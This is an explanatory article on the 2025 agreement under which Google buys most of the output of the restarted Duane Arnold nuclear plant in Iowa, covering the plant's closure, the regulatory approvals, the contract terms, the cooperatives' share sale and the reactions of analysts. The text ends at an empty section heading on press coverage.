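# NextEra Energy and Google's 2025 agreement to restart the Duane Arnold nuclear plant

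## The plant, its closure in 2020 and the first steps toward a restart

On October 27, 2025, Google and the Florida power company NextEra Energy announced that Google would buy most of the electricity from the Duane Arnold Energy Center, Iowa's only nuclear plant, for 25 years. The plant had not run since August 2020, and the contract with Google will pay for the restart. NextEra Energy (2025) expects the plant to deliver power by the first quarter of 2029 if regulators approve.

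A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy a plant's electricity on agreed terms. The expected income allows the owner to finance the plant. Duane Arnold previously had a PPA with an Iowa utility, and the plant closed mainly because that agreement ended early.

### The plant and its owners

Duane Arnold stands on about 500 acres on the west bank of the Cedar River, near the town of Palo and eight miles northwest of Cedar Rapids. It has a single General Electric boiling water reactor, in which the fuel boils water and the steam goes straight to the turbine. The plant received its operating license in February 1974 and entered commercial service a year later. In 2010 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, renewed the license for another twenty years, to February 21, 2034.

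Alliant Energy, an Iowa utility, once owned 70% of the plant through its subsidiary Interstate Power and Light. In January 2006 the subsidiary sold that share to a NextEra company, which has run the plant for the joint owners ever since, according to the Iowa Insurance Division's *In the Matter of Petition for Waiver by NextEra Energy Duane Arnold*. Central Iowa Power Cooperative (CIPCO) owned 20% and Corn Belt Power Cooperative 10%. Both are generation and transmission cooperatives, non-profit power suppliers owned by the local electric cooperatives they serve. CIPCO has 13 such members, spread over 58 of Iowa's 99 counties. The three owners still held these shares in March 2026, when the NRC's *Order Approving Direct Transfer of Licenses and Conforming Amendment* approved the transfer of the cooperatives' part to NextEra.

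Sources differ on Duane Arnold's capacity, giving it as 601 or 615 megawatts (MW). A megawatt measures the rate at which a plant produces electricity, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy from one megawatt running for an hour. In 2019, its last full year before closing, the plant generated about 5.24 million MWh, an average of 598 MW. Its capacity factor (actual output over a period, as a share of what the plant would produce at full power throughout) was therefore a little over 99% based on 601 MW, or about 97% based on 615 MW.

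Sources differ on Duane Arnold's capacity. The trade publication Utility Dive gave 601 MW in 2018, as did Certrec's *FERC Approves NextEra’s Request to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* in 2025. NextEra and Google use 615 MW, as does the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) in a letter about a possible federal loan. World Nuclear News' *Iowa nuclear plant to close in 2020* (2018) already gave 615 MW two years before the plant shut, so the 14 MW difference is not capacity added by the restart. The NRC's *Draft Environmental Assessment and Draft Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) gives 610 MW.

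All these figures describe the same reactor, which is licensed to produce 1,912 MW of heat. The share of that heat converted to electricity varies with the weather, because the cooling system condenses steam more effectively in the cold and the turbine then produces more power. According to Certrec, NextEra's filing with the federal energy regulator put the plant's historical winter peak at between 600 and 619 MW, after subtracting the plant's own consumption. So 601 MW is probably a cautious, warm-weather rating, and 615 MW is probably closer to the plant's maximum.

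### Why the plant closed

The owners decided to close Duane Arnold for commercial reasons when its license had about sixteen years left. Alliant had sold its share of the plant but remained its main customer, under a power purchase agreement that ran to 2025. The two companies discussed an extension, but the prices NextEra quoted did not look attractive for Alliant's customers, the utility's spokesman Justin Foss said, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Iowa regulators clear key hurdle for Duane Arnold nuclear restart*.

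Under the deal of July 27, 2018 (NextEra Energy, 2018), Alliant would pay NextEra $110 million in September 2020 to end the PPA that year instead of in 2025. Alliant would also buy the output of four of NextEra's Iowa wind farms, about 340 MW in all, which NextEra would refit with new equipment. Alliant expected its Iowa customers to save nearly $300 million in present value over 21 years, even after the buyout payment and the cost of replacement power. Radio Iowa's *Natural gas and wind power are the key factors in eventual closing* (2018) put the savings at $40 a year for the average customer. These forecasts date from a time when natural gas was cheap and demand was flat.

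At a capacity factor of 40%, which is good for wind, the wind farms' 340 MW yields about 1.2 million MWh a year, less than a quarter of what Duane Arnold produced in 2019. Gas had to supply much of the rest. Foss pointed to Alliant's new gas-fired plant in Marshalltown, which could reach full output within minutes when the wind dropped, while a coal plant would need hours or days.

NextEra had little financial reason to keep the reactor running. The company told investors at the time that the reactor's contribution to the net income of NextEra Energy Resources, the subsidiary that ran it, had been negligible and would remain so for several years, World Nuclear News reported. The loss was larger for Iowa, where the plant employed about 500 people and supplied 9.2% of the state's electricity and 19% of its emission-free electricity.

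NextEra set October 30, 2020, as the last day of operation. On August 10, a derecho, a violent windstorm that travels a long distance in a straight line, crossed the Cedar Rapids area with winds of up to 140 miles an hour. It cut the plant's outside power supply, and the reactor shut down automatically, according to S&P Global (2020). The wind also wrecked the cooling towers, which released leftover heat from the steam cycle into the air. NextEra told Nuclear Engineering International that the storm caused some damage to the outside of the building but none to safety systems or critical components.

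The company concluded that it could not replace the towers before October 30, and saw no point in doing so afterwards. On August 27 the site director, Dean Curtland, wrote to the NRC that the plant had permanently ceased operation on the day of the storm, and withdrew the October date (Curtland, 2020, *Certification of Permanent Cessation of Power Operations*). The NRC now gives both storm damage and market conditions as causes of the closure, but the end of the Alliant contract was the main cause, and the derecho only brought the closure forward by 81 days.

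### What decommissioning had removed by 2025

By October 12, 2020, workers had taken all the fuel out of the reactor. After NextEra certified this to the NRC, its license remained in force but no longer allowed the company to run the reactor or put fuel back in. The spent fuel cooled in a pool until crews finished moving it into dry storage casks on the site in April 2022.

The owners of a closed reactor have a decommissioning liability, the legal duty to pay for dismantling it and cleaning up the site, but they can delay the work. NextEra chose an option the NRC calls SAFSTOR, in which the owner drains and secures the plant, then leaves it standing for decades while the radioactivity decays. Full dismantling was to start in 2075, and the NRC's *Duane Arnold Energy Center* web page estimated completion in 2080.

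Because of this slow schedule, there was still a plant to restart. The reactor, turbine and control buildings all remained in 2025, along with the pumphouse, the river intake and the radioactive waste building. Demolition crews had removed what was left of the cooling towers, the large transformers, and various offices and maintenance buildings. They had also taken down the lines between the plant and its switchyard, where electrical equipment connects it to the grid. The workforce had fallen from about 386 full-time employees in 2019 to 39 in 2025, according to the NRC.

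In August 2025 NextEra said its first engineering assessment had found the reactor in "strong shape" (S&P Global, 2025). This assessment came before the NRC's inspections, but it is consistent with the known work, much of which was outside the reactor. NextEra planned to build new cooling towers, offices and warehouses, restore transmission lines, improve the sewage system and dredge at the river intake.

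### New demand for the plant's power

In 2018 Alliant could expect to save money by leaving a nuclear contract. By 2024 data centers were increasing demand for electricity across the country, and power available day and night had become more valuable. NextEra began drawing up a restart plan that year and confirmed in July that it was studying the idea. In January 2025 it sent the NRC its proposed process for returning the plant to operation.

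Other owners were already trying to restart closed plants. Holtec was preparing to restart Palisades in Michigan, and Constellation had signed a 20-year PPA with Microsoft to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On July 23, 2025, NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, told investors that the country had only three such plants and called them "unicorn-type opportunities". He meant that they could add nuclear power without the cost of building a new plant. By then NextEra was talking to possible buyers, including data center companies. It had not announced a buyer, but it expected to spend $50 million to $100 million on the project that year, which suggests some confidence that it would find one.

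On May 30, 2025, Google (2025) pledged a further $7 billion for Iowa within two years, a strong hint of where new electricity demand in the state would come from. The money was for cloud and AI infrastructure and for training electrical workers. It was to cover an expansion of Google's existing site in Council Bluffs and a new data center in Cedar Rapids, the nearest city to Duane Arnold. Construction in Cedar Rapids had been visible for months, but Google had not officially confirmed the project until then, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Google to invest another $7 billion in Iowa in next two years*. The company would not say how much of the total Cedar Rapids would get, only that the local investment was well above the long-cited figure of $576 million.

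### The federal waiver of August 2025

Before NextEra could commit to supplying power from the plant, it had to recover the plant's interconnection rights, which allow a plant to feed a stated amount of power into the grid at a given point. In Iowa, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the regional grid and power market, grants these rights. Duane Arnold's rights remained valid after the reactor closed, but NextEra had since divided them among several solar projects at the site.

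One of these projects started up in December 2024, and NextEra sold it to an Iowa subsidiary of Alliant, according to *FERC grants NextEra waiver to advance Duane Arnold nuclear restart* (Barton, 2025). (*FERC Grants NextEra Waiver Clearing Way for Iowa Nuclear Plant Restart* (Industrial Info Resources, 2025) gives the number as two.) Three more remained unbuilt and had to be in commercial operation by October 29, 2026, or MISO could end their agreements and the rights would lapse. The reactor could not replace them by then because the transformers it needed would not arrive until 2028.

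MISO has a faster route for replacing one generator with another. The owner can keep the existing connection, up to the same number of megawatts, if MISO finds that the change would not materially harm the transmission system. Otherwise the owner must join the ordinary queue for new plants, where studies can take several years. MISO designed this route for replacing old plants with newer ones, but NextEra wanted to use it to substitute a 1970s reactor for solar farms that had not yet been built.

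NextEra could not do this under the rules as they stood. The law firm's summary in Troutman Energy Report's *NextEra Receives FERC Waiver to Facilitate Nuclear Plant Restart in Iowa* (2025) gives three obstacles:

- The solar agreements belonged to subsidiaries. As their parent and affiliate, the company that owned the reactor was not entitled to request the replacement or to merge the rights.
- Some of the service had to move from a 345-kilovolt connection to a 161-kilovolt one. NextEra's studies found the two electrically equivalent.
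- The 2026 deadline was too early for the equipment and the nuclear licensing.

So NextEra asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees MISO's rules, to waive them for this one case. It proposed to combine the rights of the three unbuilt solar projects with those of an affiliate, Kinsella Energy Center, in a single agreement for the reactor. The combined rights came to as much as 619 MW, the plant's historical peak. NextEra presumably needed Kinsella's share because the solar projects already running had used part of the original allotment.

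FERC granted the request on August 25, 2025. It found that NextEra had acted in good faith, that the waiver was a one-time exception for one plant, and that it solved a concrete problem, since NextEra would otherwise lose its rights and face a costly wait in the queue. FERC also found no harm to third parties. MISO supported the request, and NextEra remained responsible for the cost of any grid upgrades.

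Pamela Mackey Taylor, director of the Sierra Club's Iowa chapter, had objected that the waiver would lead NextEra to abandon the three solar projects, that nobody had shown the reactor to be better for ratepayers, and that the NRC might never allow it to run. FERC called her arguments speculative and treated the choice between nuclear and solar power as a matter for other forums, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Federal agency grants waiver to propel potential Duane Arnold restart* and Barton's report. Her first argument was stronger than FERC's answer suggests, because NextEra's own filing, as World Nuclear News' *NextEra seeks to reconnect Duane Arnold to the grid* described it, presented the restart as a plan to pursue instead of solar development at the site. FERC replied only that no evidence showed the projects would be "wholly abandoned". They could still go ahead with other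 interconnection rights, but they had lost the ones they held.

The order moved the deadline for commercial operation to December 31, 2029. Utility Dive reported that NextEra had told FERC the reactor could be back as early as the last quarter of 2028, but had asked for another year in case equipment arrived late or the plant needed repairs. Two months after the order, NextEra and Google announced a target of the first quarter of 2029, about nine months before the deadline. The waiver secured only the plant's connection to the grid, and NextEra still needed the NRC's permission to run the reactor.

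## The October 2025 contracts with Google and the two cooperatives

NextEra announced several linked contracts on October 27, 2025. Google and CIPCO agreed to buy the plant's power, and CIPCO and Corn Belt agreed to sell NextEra their combined 30% share of the plant. NextEra and Google also agreed to look into building new reactors in the United States. The companies have described these contracts only in outline, mainly in their joint release and in NextEra's investor call the next morning.

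### The power purchase agreements

Google will buy power from the plant for 25 years, starting when it restarts. Ketchum told investors to expect the plant to be running no later than the first quarter of 2029, according to NextEra Energy's *Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

The 25-year contract would outlast the plant's current reactor license, which expires in February 2034, about five years into the contract. NextEra told the NRC in 2025 that it intended to seek another renewal, as the NRC project manager Brent Ballard noted in *Duane Arnold Energy Center and the Associated Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installation* (2026). Twenty more years would extend the license to February 2054, almost exactly when the contract would end if it started in early 2029. The companies have not said what happens to the contract if the NRC refuses the renewal.

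CIPCO will buy the rest of the output. Ketchum said it would buy 50 MW on terms consistent with Google's. In the release, NextEra Energy said the terms were the same, which suggests that CIPCO's contract also runs for 25 years. Corridor Business Journal's *NextEra, Google power purchase agreement propels Duane Arnold restart hopes* reported that CIPCO and Corn Belt would both use the 50 MW. This is probably a mistake, because NextEra named only CIPCO as a buyer, and so did Corn Belt in its newsletter.

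| Buyer | Capacity (MW) | Share of output | MWh a year at a 90% capacity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 565 | 92% | 4.45 million |
| CIPCO | 50 | 8% | 0.39 million |
| Whole plant | 615 | 100% | 4.85 million |

If the plant ran at 615 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would produce 5.39 million MWh. At 90% of that output, it would produce 4.85 million. The plant did better than 90% in 2019, but 90% is a safer assumption for a long contract because the reactor has to stop periodically for refueling. Over 25 years, Google's share would be about 111 million MWh.

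The split in the table is based on the plant's full output of 615 MW. In warm weather the plant may produce closer to 601 MW, and the companies have not said which buyer would get less. If CIPCO always receives its 50 MW, Google would then get 551 MW.

Neither company has disclosed the price, the most important missing term. Each additional $10 per MWh would add about $45 million a year to the cost of Google's share, or $1.1 billion over the contract. The companies have also not said whether the price rises with inflation, or what Google can do if the plant starts late or runs poorly. In the release they said only that the PPA makes the investment in the restart possible and covers the cost of producing the energy.

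NextEra did not reveal the cost of the restart either. Ketchum declined to give a number when two analysts asked on the call, as S&P Global (2025) also reported. He said the scope of the work was well defined because the team that had decommissioned the plant was now leading the restart. But without the contract terms, outsiders cannot tell whether Google or NextEra would pay for an overrun.

### How the power reaches Google and who pays for it

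The plant will deliver its power to the regional grid through the connection that FERC's waiver preserved. The power will mix there with the output of other plants, so nobody can direct it to a particular customer. Google's data centers draw electricity from the grid whether or not Duane Arnold is running. The PPA determines who pays for the plant's output and who can claim it as carbon-free supply.

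Companies commonly settle such contracts in one of two ways. The buyer can take ownership of the power where the plant connects to the grid, then use or resell it. Alternatively, the plant's owner can sell the power in MISO's market, and one side pays the other the difference between the market price and the contract price. NextEra and Google have not said which method they chose.

The plant's spokesman, Bill Orlove, told Corridor Business Journal that all the power would be used in Iowa. That fairly describes the buyers, since Google wants the power for its Iowa operations and CIPCO serves Iowa cooperatives, but it cannot be literally true of the electricity because MISO's grid crosses state lines.

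The release also includes a promise that Iowa's energy customers "will not bear any costs associated with the power Google purchases". This covers about 565 MW of the plant's output but not CIPCO's 50 MW, which the cooperative will buy on the same terms as Google and its members will pay for through their rates. If those terms prove expensive, rural customers will bear part of the cost of the restart.

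The promise also does not cover costs that come from Google's demand for power rather than from the plant. A new data center may require transmission lines, substations or backup power plants, and regulators decide how much of their cost other customers pay. The companies also did not promise lower bills. They said the restart would add generating capacity in the region, which could hold market prices down, but Google's new data centers will use much of the added power.

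### The purchase of the cooperatives' shares

On October 24, 2025, three days before the announcement, NextEra signed separate agreements with CIPCO and Corn Belt to buy their shares of the plant, which totaled 30%. When an analyst asked what the shares had cost, Ketchum replied that NextEra had received them in exchange for taking over the cooperatives' decommissioning liability. He added that NextEra had "more than ample" funds already set aside.

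NextEra Energy's *Application for Order Consenting to Direct Transfer of Licenses* (2025) estimates that if the plant never restarts, dismantling it and looking after its spent fuel until 2080 will cost $1.04 billion in 2025 dollars. The cooperatives' 30% share is about $313 million.

Each owner has its own trust fund for decommissioning costs. The cooperatives keep the money in theirs, although a buyer that takes over a decommissioning liability would normally want the money saved for it as well. The application included a request that the NRC let them close their trusts and spend the money for the benefit of their members. If the cooperatives have saved in proportion to NextEra, their trusts hold roughly $264 million between them. The deal could therefore free considerable money for CIPCO and Corn Belt, even though Ketchum mentioned no cash payment.

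NextEra would then have to pay the whole cost from its own trust, which held about $617 million in late 2025, $428 million less than the estimated cost. But most of the spending would come in the 2070s, and the fund can grow until then. The NRC allows owners to assume growth of 2% a year above inflation. On that assumption, the Ballard evaluation shows the fund reaching $881 million by the end of 2073 and still holding about $316 million after the work is finished. "More than ample" is therefore a reasonable description, but it depends on investments earning that return for half a century.

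If the plant restarts, NextEra's decommissioning trust must meet a minimum that the NRC sets by formula for operating reactors. In 2025 the minimum for Duane Arnold was $637 million, and the trust was about $20 million short. NextEra projects that growth until the license expires in 2034, and during seven years of dismantling afterwards, will bring the fund to $778 million. A 20-year license renewal would allow more growth and bring the balance above $1 billion. NextEra said it would provide additional financial assurance if the fund was still below the minimum when the company applied to restart the plant.

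### What CIPCO and Corn Belt gain and give up

Both cooperatives avoid the risks of owning a restarted reactor. As owners, they would presumably have had to pay their share of the work, which could have been a very large sum for non-profit suppliers. As a rough indication, 30% of the $1.9 billion federal loan announced in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026) is $570 million. The cooperatives also no longer bear the risk of decommissioning costs rising over the next fifty years. In the application to the NRC, they said that their members would be better served if they used the resources for other purposes.

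CIPCO will buy 50 MW, about two-fifths of the 123 MW it could have had as an owner with its 20% share. Its chief executive, Andrew St. John, said in the joint release that CIPCO was "thrilled" about the return of nuclear energy and that the restart would strengthen its power mix with clean, steady generation. CIPCO gets a long-term supply without investing in the reactor, but it will pay the contract price instead of receiving power as an owner. That price is undisclosed, so it is unclear whether this is a good bargain.

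Corn Belt is leaving the plant altogether by selling its 10% share, which corresponds to 61.5 MW, or about 485,000 MWh a year at a 90% capacity factor. Its general manager, Jacob Olberding, said the decision came after months of discussion with the board, NextEra and Basin Electric, the larger cooperative that supplies most of Corn Belt's power. In the cooperative's newsletter (Corn Belt Power Cooperative, 2025), he said the sale "minimizes risk for our organization and our primary power supplier" and helps NextEra and Google return the plant to operation.

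Corn Belt's membership in Basin Electric probably explains much of the difference between the two cooperatives. Duane Arnold had provided a large part of Corn Belt's energy before the cooperative joined Basin, according to Corn Belt Power Cooperative's *Duane Arnold reactor to remain shutdown after storms*. With Basin as its main supplier, Corn Belt had less need for a share in a reactor.

But according to the same newsletter, Basin would raise its wholesale rates by about 10% in January 2026, partly to pay for new power plants. Basin expects future plants to cost $2,700 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with an average book value of $800 for its existing ones. Corn Belt has given up a local source of power when new capacity is expensive. It may still have made the right choice, since power from the restarted reactor might also have been expensive and Corn Belt would have carried more of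 the risk.

### Approval of the sale

NextEra and the cooperatives asked the NRC on November 25, 2025, for permission to transfer the cooperatives' part of the plant's licenses. They said the restart could continue without the transfer, but having a single owner would put them in the best position to restart the plant.

Nobody requested a hearing on the application, the one public submission was generally supportive, and Iowa's state official had no comments. The NRC approved the transfer on March 30, 2026. Its staff agreed that NextEra's trust was sufficient without the cooperatives' money, but they assessed Duane Arnold only as a closed plant because the NRC had not yet authorized a restart. The staff did not determine whether the trust is large enough for an operating reactor.

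The sale also transfers the cooperatives' ownership of the spent fuel to NextEra. NextEra planned to ask for the Department of Energy's consent to take over all rights and duties under the federal contract for disposing of the fuel. The company assumes the government will remove the fuel around 2080. Until then, NextEra would be responsible for storing it, and the federal government would reimburse the annual costs.

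The order in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Direct Transfer of Licenses* (2026) voids the agency's approval if the license transfer has not taken place within a year, although the NRC can extend the deadline for good cause. It is unclear whether the sale had closed by early December 2026. If it had not, the companies have until March 30, 2027, to complete it or obtain an extension.

### The agreement on new reactors

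The second agreement between NextEra and Google is much less definite than the PPA. The companies will "explore the development of new nuclear generation" in the United States, but they announced no site, reactor design, budget or date. The release does not commit Google to buy power from any new reactor or NextEra to build one.

On the investor call, Ketchum was enthusiastic about new reactors but cautious about paying for them. He said NextEra probably had 6,000 MW of small modular reactor capacity across Duane Arnold and its two other sites, Point Beach and Seabrook. That is nearly ten times Duane Arnold's capacity. Manufacturers hope to build small modular reactors largely in factories. NextEra operates none, so Ketchum evidently meant room for future reactors.

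He described new reactors as a possible later stage of "data center hubs", where solar power and batteries would supply the first buildings and gas or nuclear plants would follow years later. NextEra would go ahead only with a contract and financing that limited its exposure. This suggests that customers or other investors would have to accept much of the risk of delays and cost overruns. There is no clear evidence that the agreement had led to a specific reactor project by December 2026.

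### The forecasts for jobs and the Iowa economy

NextEra and Google also released forecasts from an economic study without saying who conducted it. The study projected more than 1,600 jobs across Iowa during construction, including over 800 in Linn County, where the plant stands. These totals include "indirect" jobs at suppliers and "induced" jobs at businesses where workers spend their wages, so fewer people would work on the site itself. Ketchum told investors that the companies were "creating more than 1,600 jobs" without mentioning that the figure was for the construction period.

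According to the study, the plant would have fewer long-term jobs, about 400 full-time once it is running, which would roughly restore the 2019 workforce of 386. The Department of Energy gave somewhat different figures in September 2026, with nearly 1,500 jobs during construction and more than 450 during operation.

The study also predicted more than $340 million a year in economic output for Iowa while the plant operates, including over $320 million in Linn County. Output in such studies usually means total sales rather than extra income for residents. Local governments would receive an average of $3 million a year in taxes for schools, infrastructure and fire and rescue services.

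The companies said the restart would bring Iowa more than $9 billion in economic benefits. They did not explain the figure in the release, but $340 million a year for 25 years is $8.5 billion, so the total probably covers the full Google contract and the construction work before it. Most of the benefits would depend on the NRC allowing the reactor to run beyond 2034.

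## Google's reasons and the response of analysts and the press

In a blog post on the day of the announcement, Google (2025) said the plant would supply more than 600 MW of "always-on" nuclear power to the regional grid and support its growing cloud and AI computing in Iowa. It added that reopening an existing plant was the fastest way to get large-scale nuclear power for AI in the near term. In the joint release, Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Google and its parent company Alphabet, called the partnership a model for investments that build energy capacity and supply clean power "while protecting affordability".

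Google's other nuclear deals support the point about speed. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) lists 500 MW of small reactors from Kairos Power, due between 2030 and 2035, and 200 MW from a fusion plant that Commonwealth Fusion Systems hopes to start in the early 2030s. Both depend on new designs, unlike Duane Arnold, which ran for 45 years.

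Affordability is harder to judge. Porat presumably meant other customers' bills, since the companies promised that Iowans would not pay for Google's power. But Ketchum said on the investor call that returns were higher than he had ever seen in the industry, because demand exceeded supply and sellers could charge premiums. Those premiums benefit NextEra's shareholders but not other electricity buyers, including CIPCO.

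### The Iowa data centers

Google is building a data center in southwest Cedar Rapids and has proposed another beside the reactor at Palo. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI data centers through satellite images and permits, describes the Cedar Rapids site as three buildings. About half of the first building's cooling towers were still under construction in April 2026, but in July Epoch AI's *Google Cedar Rapids* (2026) projected that this building would be running by the end of the year with 87 MW of computing equipment, and that the three together would reach 261 MW by May 2027. Based on Google's average, cooling and other overhead would add roughly 9%, for a total of about 285 MW.

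The Palo project is at an earlier stage and has caused more trouble. Iowa Public Radio's *How Google's plan to build a data center created a rift* (2026) reported that Google wants to build on 545 acres just north of the town, next to the plant and its solar panels. The land lies outside the town limits, so Google first negotiated with Linn County. In February 2026 the county approved rules on data centers' water use and economic incentives. Skibell and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *Data centers' new tool* that Google left the talks two weeks later and said it would ask Palo to annex the land.

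In July Palo passed its own data center ordinance, and the county considered exempting Google from its new restrictions, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Linn County considers exception for Google* (2026). The county's supervisors had voted two to one for a moratorium on data centers. Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center moratorium approved* (2026) reported that Supervisor Brandy Meisheid, who had at first supported the Google site, said her position had shifted since February.

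At a public meeting in October, Google said it hoped to break ground early in 2027, start operating within two years and finish all six buildings by 2031. It expected the campus to use 10 to 14 million gallons of water a day, according to KCRR's *Google Answers Residents' Questions About Proposed Palo Data Center* (2026). Billingham (2026) reported in *Google gives Palo details and water study on data center* that Google also agreed to pay for a regional water study led by the county. In late October the project still needed approval from Palo's city council.

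### Carbon-free energy around the clock

Google aims to match its electricity use with carbon-free energy in every hour and every region by 2030. To measure progress, Google Cloud, the company's cloud computing business, publishes a score for each region. The score is the share of Google's electricity that was carbon-free in each hour, averaged over the year. It counts both the clean power already on the local grid and the clean power Google has contracted there.

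Matching clean power to use hour by hour is a much stricter test than matching totals over a year. Suppose a data center uses a steady 100 MW, and its owner buys power from a wind farm that produces 200 MW in one hour and nothing in the next. The wind farm produces as much over the two hours as the data center uses, so an annual count would give 100%. The hourly count gives 50%, leaving aside other clean power on the grid, because surplus wind in one hour cannot supply the next. A contract for 100 MW from a running reactor would score 100% on both counts.

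Google matched all its 2025 electricity use with renewable purchases, for the ninth year in a row, according to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026). But its hourly share was only 65%. That share had risen from 64% to 66% in 2024, then fell as the data centers' consumption grew by 38% to 42 million MWh.

Google's total greenhouse gas emissions rose 18% in 2025, the largest annual increase it has reported, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). They were 81% above the 2019 level, which Google aims to halve by 2030, the trade publication ESG Dive reported. Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, wrote that its climate goals were "getting harder" to reach. Most of the increase came from making chips, servers and other AI hardware. Emissions from Google's own operations fell 2% under an accounting method that credits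 clean power purchases. Duane Arnold could help reduce emissions from Google's electricity use, but not those from its suppliers.

In Iowa the reactor would be most useful when the wind is weak. Wind supplied about 61% of the state's generation in 2025 and fossil fuels 35%, according to the Iowa Environmental Council's *Iowa Electric Generation Condition of the State 2026* (2026). More wind farms would add most of their output in hours when the state already has plenty of wind power. A reactor's output doesn't depend on the wind, so it can replace coal and gas in the hours when new wind farms would add little. It also produces more per megawatt of capacity than wind. At a 90% capacity factor, Google's 565 MW would generate as much in a year as about 1,270 MW of wind at 40%.

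But Google's Iowa regions already scored 88% and 84% in 2025, compared with 57% in Northern Virginia and 31% in South Carolina, so growth in demand explains the purchase better than a wish to raise the company's average score. New data centers would lower the Iowa scores unless Google added matching clean supply, and closed reactors fit for a restart are rare. Google's expected share of the plant's output, 4.45 million MWh a year, equals about a tenth of what its data centers worldwide used in 2025. The gain in its global score would be smaller than that, because much of Iowa's electricity is already carbon-free and Google's demand is still rising.

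Google will still depend on the grid for reliability because the reactor will not run all the time. Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California's business school told Marshall (2025), in *Google, NextEra strike deal to restart Iowa nuclear plant*, that data centers need power 99.995% of the time, which allows less than half an hour without power a year. A plant with a 90% capacity factor loses the equivalent of 36 days of full output a year, mostly when it stops for refueling. While the reactor is down, Google's hourly score will depend on wind and whatever else is running.

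### Whether the restart adds supply

The restart would add capacity to the 2025 grid, but compared with 2019 it would only replace what the closure removed. *Iowa Electricity Profile 2024* (2025), from the federal energy statistics agency EIA, gives the state's 2024 generation as 70.5 million MWh. The plant's expected output of 4.85 million MWh a year equals about 7% of that total. Output could be lower in some years. In 2010 the plant generated 4.45 million MWh, according to EIA, a capacity factor of about 85%.

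It is fair to count the plant's output as new in 2029, since the plant would otherwise have stayed closed. It is also fair to subtract the output of the planned solar farms whose interconnection rights went to the reactor, unless NextEra builds those farms elsewhere.

Timing is the weaker part of Google's claim, because Duane Arnold cannot offset the Cedar Rapids site's emissions in 2027 or 2028. If Epoch AI's projection is right, the site will reach its full 261 MW more than a year and a half before the reactor's target date. At full power, including overhead, it would use about 2.5 million MWh a year. The grid serving Google's Iowa regions emits an average of 417 to 432 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the site would account for a little over 1 million metric tons a year before any credit for clean power that Google buys.

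Dennis Wamsted, an analyst at the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a think tank, told a reporter for the City University of New York's journalism school that he saw a "big timing mismatch" between AI and nuclear power in general. CUNY (2025) reported that a nuclear project usually takes 10 to 20 years or more, compared with about three for wind and solar. Those figures are for new plants. Duane Arnold is supposed to run a little over three years after the contract, about as fast as a wind or solar farm. Wamsted's objection is therefore much weaker for this restart than for new reactors, although it still applies to Cedar Rapids.

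Once the reactor is running, Google's share would exceed the needs of the Cedar Rapids site by about 280 MW at full output. The region's gain from this surplus depends largely on the Palo campus, which could start up at about the same time.

### The response of investors and analysts

NextEra's shares rose as much as 3.4% on October 27, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Buy Power From Old NextEra Reactor, Fox Business Says* (2025). CUNY reported a 1.9% gain to a record $86.03, presumably the closing price. S&P Global reported that the shares were down nearly 3% by midday on October 28.

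Neither move reliably measures what investors thought of the deal. NextEra had been talking about a restart for more than a year, so the share price probably already reflected some of its value. The company also published quarterly results on October 28. They beat analysts' forecasts, but NextEra had removed about 900 MW of delayed projects from its construction backlog, which Steve Fleishman of Wolfe Research asked about on the earnings call.

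Alex Kania, an analyst at the brokerage BTIG, estimated the restart's direct value at about $1 a share, or 1%. He considered the news constructive but "not unexpected", according to TheFly, and kept his recommendation to buy the shares. Kania also saw the deal as a sign that large technology companies wanted steady carbon-free power, which could matter more to NextEra than the plant.

The analysts' main unanswered question was how much the restart would cost. Fleishman and Shahriar Pourreza of Wells Fargo both asked Ketchum, but neither got a figure. When Pourreza brought up the $1.6 billion restart in Pennsylvania for comparison, Ketchum said that touring Duane Arnold had felt as if "we just kind of put a lock on the door" and then opened it again. This overstated the plant's readiness, since the site had no cooling towers or large transformers, though Ketchum acknowledged that work remained.

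### What NextEra expects to earn

Ketchum told investors he expected the plant to add an average of up to $0.16 a year to adjusted earnings per share over its first ten years of operation, but he did not give a cost. Adjusted earnings leave out items that the company considers unrepresentative of its normal business.

The forecast of up to $0.16 a share amounts to as much as about $330 million a year, based on NextEra's results for the third quarter of 2025. Adjusted earnings that quarter were $2.35 billion, or $1.13 a share, which implies about 2.08 billion shares. The total would change if NextEra issued or bought back shares before 2029.

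CUNY reported that the deal would raise earnings per share by roughly 14% a year. This figure appears to come from mistakenly comparing the forecast increase for a whole year, $0.16 a share, with the $1.13 a share that NextEra earned in one quarter. The increase is about 4% of the $3.70 a share that NextEra hoped to earn in 2025, at the top of its range.

Part of the $330 million would come from taxpayers. Ketchum expected the plant to qualify for a production tax credit, which reduces a company's federal tax bill by a set amount for each megawatt-hour it produces, and for a 10% bonus on the credit for plants in an "energy community", a legal category for areas with certain economic ties to the energy industry. He did not name the statute or the rate. Each $10 per MWh of credit would be worth about $48 million a year at a 90% capacity factor, or $53 million with the bonus. The credit would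 therefore support the restart alongside the Google contract, even if Google covers the cost of producing the power it buys.

Dividing $330 million by 4.85 million MWh gives a profit of nearly $70 per megawatt-hour, not the contract price. Calculating the price would require adding fuel, wages, maintenance, interest, taxes and the gradual write-off of the restart investment, then subtracting the tax credit. NextEra has not published those figures for the plant. A higher contract price could produce the same profit if the restart were more expensive.

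Two other analysts asked about the forecast. Carly Davenport of Goldman Sachs asked how much earnings would vary from year to year, and Ketchum said they would not vary significantly, apart from a small effect in refueling years. Nick Amicucci of Evercore ISI asked about the supply of nuclear fuel, since the United States expects to lose access to Russian enriched uranium in 2028. Ketchum replied that the forecast already reflected the fuel market. He gave no figure for the last fifteen years of Google's contract.

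### How the press covered the deal

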